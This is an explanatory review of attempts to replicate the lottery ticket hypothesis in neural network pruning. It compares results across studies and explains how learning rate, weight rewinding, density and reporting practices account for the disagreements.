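In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, researchers at Berkeley and Tsinghua tested whether a pruned network needs its original starting weights. They used PyTorch, k = 0 and two initial learning rates. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent after one-shot pruning, averaged over five runs.

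| Network and density | Learning rate | Full network | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 20% | 0.1 | 93.76 | 93.74 | 93.72 |
| VGG-16, 5% | 0.1 | 93.76 | 93.18 | 93.05 |
| ResNet-50, 20% | 0.1 | 93.48 | 91.83 | 91.69 |
| ResNet-50, 5% | 0.1 | 93.48 | 88.75 | 88.59 |
| VGG-16, 20% | 0.01 | 92.69 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
| VGG-16, 5% | 0.01 | 92.69 | 92.58 | 91.83 |
| ResNet-50, 20% | 0.01 | 91.06 | 90.92 | 89.71 |
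| ResNet-50, 5% | 0.01 | 91.06 | 87.76 | 87.20 |

The original initial weights helped in every case at a learning rate of 0.01 but made no real difference at 0.1. At the lower rate, VGG-16 with 5% of its weights came within 0.11 percentage points of the full network's accuracy and beat its reinitialised copy by 0.75 points. Frankle and colleagues got similar results for VGG-16 at that rate and almost the same density, where the pruned network was 0.1 points below the full network and 1.4 points above the reinitialised copy. The results at 0.01 therefore independently replicate the lottery ticket effect.

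It also shows that the effect has little practical value. For both networks and both densities, a reinitialised network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 was more accurate than the ticket trained at 0.01. Anyone who wants an accurate sparse network would choose the higher rate, where the original weights don't matter.

With structured pruning, the original starting weights did not help at either learning rate. At 0.01, a VGG-16 with some of its filters removed reached 92.65% accuracy from its original starting weights and 92.67% from new ones. Removing whole filters leaves a narrower dense network, which may be easier to train from any starting weights than a network with individual weights removed.

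### Frankle and Carbin's reply on sparsity

Frankle and Carbin replied that the two groups had studied different sparsities. On VGG-19, they confirmed that reinitialised networks match the full network with up to 80% of the weights deleted. But their winning tickets still matched it with 98.5% deleted, while reinitialised copies at that sparsity were much less accurate. They suggested that a large network has enough spare weights to train from almost any initial weights until pruning becomes extreme.

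In a later comparison, Frankle and colleagues again found that the accuracy of reinitialised VGG-19 networks fell steadily beyond 80% sparsity, while the tickets kept full accuracy up to 99%. ResNet-20 has about 1/75 as many weights as VGG-19, and its reinitialised subnetworks lost accuracy at much lower sparsity.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because these VGG-19 tickets depended on warmup. At a learning rate of 0.1 without warmup, pruning further does not make the original weights useful, as Frankle and colleagues showed in 2020 with VGG-16 at 1.5% density. The starting weights matter only if the network is sparse enough and the first training steps are small enough.

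Frankle and Carbin also wrote that the Berkeley and Tsinghua group had no data beyond 80% sparsity, but the published version of *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* includes results at 95%. At that sparsity, VGG-19 with new starting weights reached 93.21% accuracy after normal training and 93.63% after longer training, compared with 93.50% for the full network. Blalock and colleagues point out that the two papers refer to each other and that simultaneous revisions have made those references impossible to resolve, which may explain why Frankle and Carbin's description doesn't match the published version.

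### ResNet-50 and the Transformer

Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the claim on much harder tasks. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the dense network reached 76.69% accuracy, and a Transformer on English-to-German translation, where the dense network scored 27.29 BLEU. They then applied each network's final mask to its initial weights and trained the resulting subnetwork, at densities from 50% down to 2%.

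No subnetwork did as well as the network pruned during training, and the gap widened as sparsity increased. Subnetworks given new starting weights also fell short, even with twice as many training steps. Rescaling those weights to allow for the missing connections did not help, as the Berkeley and Tsinghua group had also found. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, because Gale and colleagues made five masks per sparsity for the Transformer and trained each five times. For ResNet-50, they made three masks and trained each three times.

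Their masks came from gradual pruning within a single training run, not from IMP, and deleted weights could return. In later experiments on ResNet-50, success depended more on the step to which the weights were reset than on which of these two methods made the mask, so the pruning method is probably not the main reason for the failure. Frankle and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 with IMP, and resetting to k = 0 still failed on ImageNet. Evci and colleagues used masks from gradual pruning but rewound the weights to about epoch 6, and their ResNet-50 tickets trained well.

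Gale and colleagues attributed their result to the scale of the networks and the difficulty of the tasks. That explanation fits the evidence at k = 0, but rewinding to a later iteration worked on the same ResNet-50 task. Their experiments are good evidence against the original procedure at that scale, but Gale and colleagues did not test the revised hypothesis.

### A stricter definition of a winning ticket

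Ma and colleagues argued that much of the controversy came from poorly trained dense networks and loose criteria. They proposed five conditions:

1. The subnetwork is sparse enough to be useful, and it trains for enough epochs.
2. A small dense network with the same depth and number of weights is clearly less accurate.
3. At some learning rate, the subnetwork clearly beats its reinitialised copy trained at any learning rate.
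4. At some learning rate, the subnetwork about matches the dense network trained at the same rate.
5. At some learning rate, the subnetwork about matches the dense network trained at its best rate.

In the third condition, "clearly" means by more than 0.5 percentage points. "About matches" means falling short by at most 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1 point on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and 1.5 points on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues call a subnetwork that meets all five conditions a "jackpot" ticket and one that meets only the first four a "secondary prize". They classify most tickets in earlier work as secondary prizes.

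The first condition is weaker than it looks. Ma and colleagues set the useful level at about 60% sparsity, where a device can start to run the network faster. But in Frankle and colleagues' experiments, randomly pruned VGG-16 networks still matched the full network's accuracy at 60%, so matching it at that sparsity would not require careful selection of which weights to keep.

Ma and colleagues tested five networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found no clear jackpot ticket at any learning rate. MobileNet-v1 (a compact image network) on CIFAR-10 at 83.2% sparsity and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 came close. Secondary prizes were common on these small datasets. For example, ResNet-20 had one on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 91.4% sparsity. ResNets generally did better at low learning rates, while networks without shortcuts did better at higher ones.

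The fifth condition usually ruled out ResNet-20. In one comparison, Ma and colleagues made its mask at a learning rate of 0.01 and trained the subnetwork at several other rates. The best accuracy was 89.7%. The dense network reached 90.3% when trained at 0.01 and 92.4% when trained at 0.1. IMP subnetworks with masks made at 0.1 reached at most 87.3%.

VGG-16 failed the third condition instead. At 91.4% sparsity it matched the dense network, but its reinitialised copy was less than half a point behind. By the letter of the original hypothesis this subnetwork would still count, because the hypothesis requires only that a subnetwork train to full accuracy from its original weights. The third condition adds a test of why it does. (Ma and colleagues are inconsistent about VGG-16. Their text credits it with secondary prizes at 94.5% sparsity or more, while their summary table gives it none.)

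They may also have stopped pruning this network too early. Their CIFAR experiments ended at 4.4% density, whereas Frankle and colleagues' VGG-16 with warmup matched at 1.5%. That ticket reached 93.2% accuracy, at least 2 points above its reinitialised copies and 0.5 points below the best dense network. On these rounded figures it is exactly at the limit of the fifth condition, so VGG-16 may still contain a jackpot ticket.

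On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had no clear ticket of either kind. The Tiny-ImageNet result doesn't rule out tickets at lower learning rates, because the lowest rate shown was 0.05, ten times the rate that worked for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. One-shot pruning also beat iterative pruning for every ResNet on these two datasets, so the advantage of iterative pruning in smaller experiments doesn't always carry over to larger ones.

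### The studies side by side

The table lists the main attempts to repeat or extend the original results. The density column gives the range tested or the lowest density reached.

| Study | Code | Network and data | Learning rate | k | Density | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* | Own, PyTorch | VGG-16 and ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0 | 80% to 5% | Original weights don't help |
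| Same | Same | Same | 0.01 | 0 | 80% to 5% | Original weights help by 0.2 to 1.2 points |
| Gale and colleagues | Own, with a TensorFlow pruning library | ResNet-50, ImageNet; Transformer, translation | Standard schedules | 0 | 50% to 2% | No winning tickets |
| Ma and colleagues | Own | Five networks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.005 to 0.2 | 0 | 41% to 4.4% | Tickets mostly match only weaker dense networks |
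| *Reproducibility Study* | Own, TensorFlow 2, from the paper alone | ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Not given | Down to 4.4% | Rewinding again beats fine-tuning |
| Same | Same | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Not given | Down to 1% | Learning rate rewinding loses accuracy |
| Fladmark and colleagues | OpenLTH | LeNet, MNIST | Not given | 0 | Down to 0.4% | IMP beats random pruning; no reinitialised control |
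| Chameleon | Own repository | LeNet, MNIST | Not given | 0 | 33% | Full accuracy, but too dense to test the claim |

None of these studies repeats the central LeNet experiment with independent code, a reinitialised control and densities below 20%. Zhou and colleagues came closer with their experiments on the signs of starting weights in LeNet and the Conv networks.

### What explains the disagreements

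Learning rate best explains why results differ, because changing it reverses the result within a single codebase. Frankle and Carbin, the Berkeley and Tsinghua group, and Ma and colleagues all found that the original weights helped deep networks at low learning rates but not at 0.1. Few lottery ticket findings have such consistent support from separate groups. However, rates from different papers are not quite comparable, because batch sizes differ. Ma and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks with 64 images per batch, while Frankle and Carbin used 128 for ResNet-20. Smaller batches make each step noisier, so the same rate disturbs training more.

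At standard learning rates, moving the rewinding step k from 0 to an early training step is enough to make iterative magnitude pruning succeed on ResNet-20, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, where it otherwise fails. Lower learning rates and later rewinding probably both work by making the subnetwork more stable to SGD noise. Other groups' results also support rewinding. Morcos and colleagues relied on it for their transfer experiments, and Ma and colleagues found that rewinding to epoch 8 of 160 consistently improved accuracy on CIFAR.

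After these two, density matters most, because it determines whether a control can fail. VGG-19 trains well from new weights at 20% density but not at 1.5%, at least with warmup. Two groups can therefore test the same network correctly at different densities and reach opposite conclusions. The useful range of densities also depends on the network, because 20% of VGG-19 is 4 million weights and 20% of ResNet-20 is only 55,000.

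Whether a subnetwork counts as a winning ticket can also depend on the dense baseline's accuracy. Frankle and Carbin's full ResNet-20 reached 90.5%. The same architecture later reached 91.7% in Frankle and colleagues' experiments, 92.3% in Ma and colleagues' and 92.46% in Mikler's. With warmup, Frankle and Carbin's ticket reached 90.5% at 27.1% density, which matched their own full network but was about 2 points below Mikler's. The result can also depend on how far below the full network's accuracy a subnetwork may fall and still count. Frankle and Carbin's VGG-19 subnetworks trained at a low learning rate came within a point of the full network but did not match it, so under a strict definition they were not winning tickets.

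Training length affects whether results replicate, partly because a dense network is easier to match after a short run. Longer training can also help the reinitialised controls. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, some of these controls trained for more epochs than the dense network because each epoch took less computation. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 60% of its convolutional weights removed, the extra training raised the control's accuracy from 73.69% to 74.91%, still below the 76.09% reached by fine-tuning the trained weights.

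Disagreements between results depend less on how the mask was found than on whether pruning removes whole filters or individual weights. Gradual pruning and IMP both fail on ResNet-50 at k = 0, and both give good subnetworks with rewinding. Results about filter pruning, however, don't carry over to pruning individual weights.

Too few seeds can't explain the main disputes. Gale and colleagues' negative result held over many runs, and several of the gaps between tickets and controls are 2 points or more. The number of seeds matters more in borderline cases. Ma and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and MobileNet-v1 was within about half a point of the thresholds for beating its control and for matching the dense network, so a few more runs could change either result.

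Finally, a misleading network name can lead researchers to replicate a result on the wrong network. Frankle and Carbin labelled their ResNet-20 as ResNet-18. The real ResNet-18, which Ma and colleagues trained on CIFAR, has about 41 times as many weights. The name ResNet-50 in the Berkeley and Tsinghua group's CIFAR-10 experiment may also be misleading. That network was barely more accurate than their ResNet-56 (93.48% against 93.14%), which suggests it was a narrow network built for CIFAR rather than the much larger ImageNet one.

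"Sparsity" usually means the fraction of weights removed, but in one of Frankle and colleagues' tables, the "Sparsity" column lists 16.7% for a ResNet-20 that keeps 16.7% of its weights. Someone who took the heading literally would remove only 16.7% of the weights, and at that level even random pruning works.

### Reporting problems across the field

These problems extend well beyond lottery tickets. Blalock, Frankle and colleagues examined 81 pruning papers and found 195 combinations of dataset and architecture. The most common, VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one.

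Papers often described their networks and measurements ambiguously. "ResNet-50" can mean either of two designs, and "VGG-16" often meant a modified network with smaller layers or added normalisation. Some papers used the percentage "pruned" to mean the share of weights removed, while others used it to mean the share left. Estimates of the arithmetic needed to run AlexNet on one image ranged from 371 million to 1.5 billion operations.

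To see how much such details matter, Blalock and colleagues pruned more than 800 networks with common code. In one test, they trained two copies of ResNet-56 at different learning rates and pruned each with layerwise and global methods. The methods did about equally well on one copy, but global pruning was better at high sparsity on the other. Even when only the change in accuracy was reported, layerwise pruning on one copy could look better than global pruning on the other, although it was never better when both methods started from the same copy.

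A comparison that takes its baseline from another group's paper is weak evidence, even if both papers use the same name for the architecture. Blalock and colleagues recommend running all methods with the same code and starting networks, on at least three combinations of dataset and architecture. They also recommend testing at least five levels of pruning and reporting averages and standard deviations over repeated runs.

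In 2023, three years after their audit, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* again described pruning benchmarks as distorted, partly because several papers had used badly chosen training settings. It proposes that researchers first agree on what makes a comparison fair, and it treats the trainability of the pruned network as central to that question.
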